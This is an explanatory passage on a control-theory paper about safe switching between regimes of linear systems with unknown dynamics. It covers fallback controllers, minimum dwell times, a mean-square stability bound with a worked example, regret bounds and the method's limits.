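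*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) extends these ideas to linear systems whose dynamics are unknown in every regime. An outside party reveals which regime comes next, and the controller decides when to switch. One of its motivating examples is a doctor who changes a patient's treatment but must give each drug time to work.

During each stay, their algorithm uses a learned controller if it has enough data on the present regime. Otherwise it uses a fallback that the engineer already knows to be stabilising. It also calculates a minimum stay from the data, allowing for errors in the estimated dynamics. With high probability, this ensures that

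E[|x|² at the next switch] ≤ α E[|x|² at the last switch] + βσ²,

where |x| is the distance of the state from the origin, σ² is the noise variance and α is a number below 1 that the engineer chooses. The distance therefore stays bounded on average, however many switches occur.

For example, if α = 0.5 and βσ² = 0.01 square metres, the mean squared distance at a switch settles at or below 0.02 square metres. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the system is then more than a metre from the origin at any given switch is at most 2%. This doesn't bound the probability of leaving a safe region between switches or at some point during a mission. β can also be large, since it grows with the sixth power of a number that describes how far the controlled system can overshoot before it settles, and is 729 when that number is 3.

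Chekan and colleagues also bound the extra control cost caused by not knowing the dynamics. This extra cost grows more slowly than the number of switches, apart from a term for switches into regimes with a higher control cost. The number of stays in a regime that need the fallback grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of switches.

The algorithm needs a stabilising fallback and a good initial estimate of the dynamics for every regime. Its controllers are linear, so the guarantee does not cover neural networks. The regimes may differ in their dynamics, but the noise must have the same variance in all of them. The guarantee therefore does not cover a change from calm air to a storm that only strengthens the gusts.
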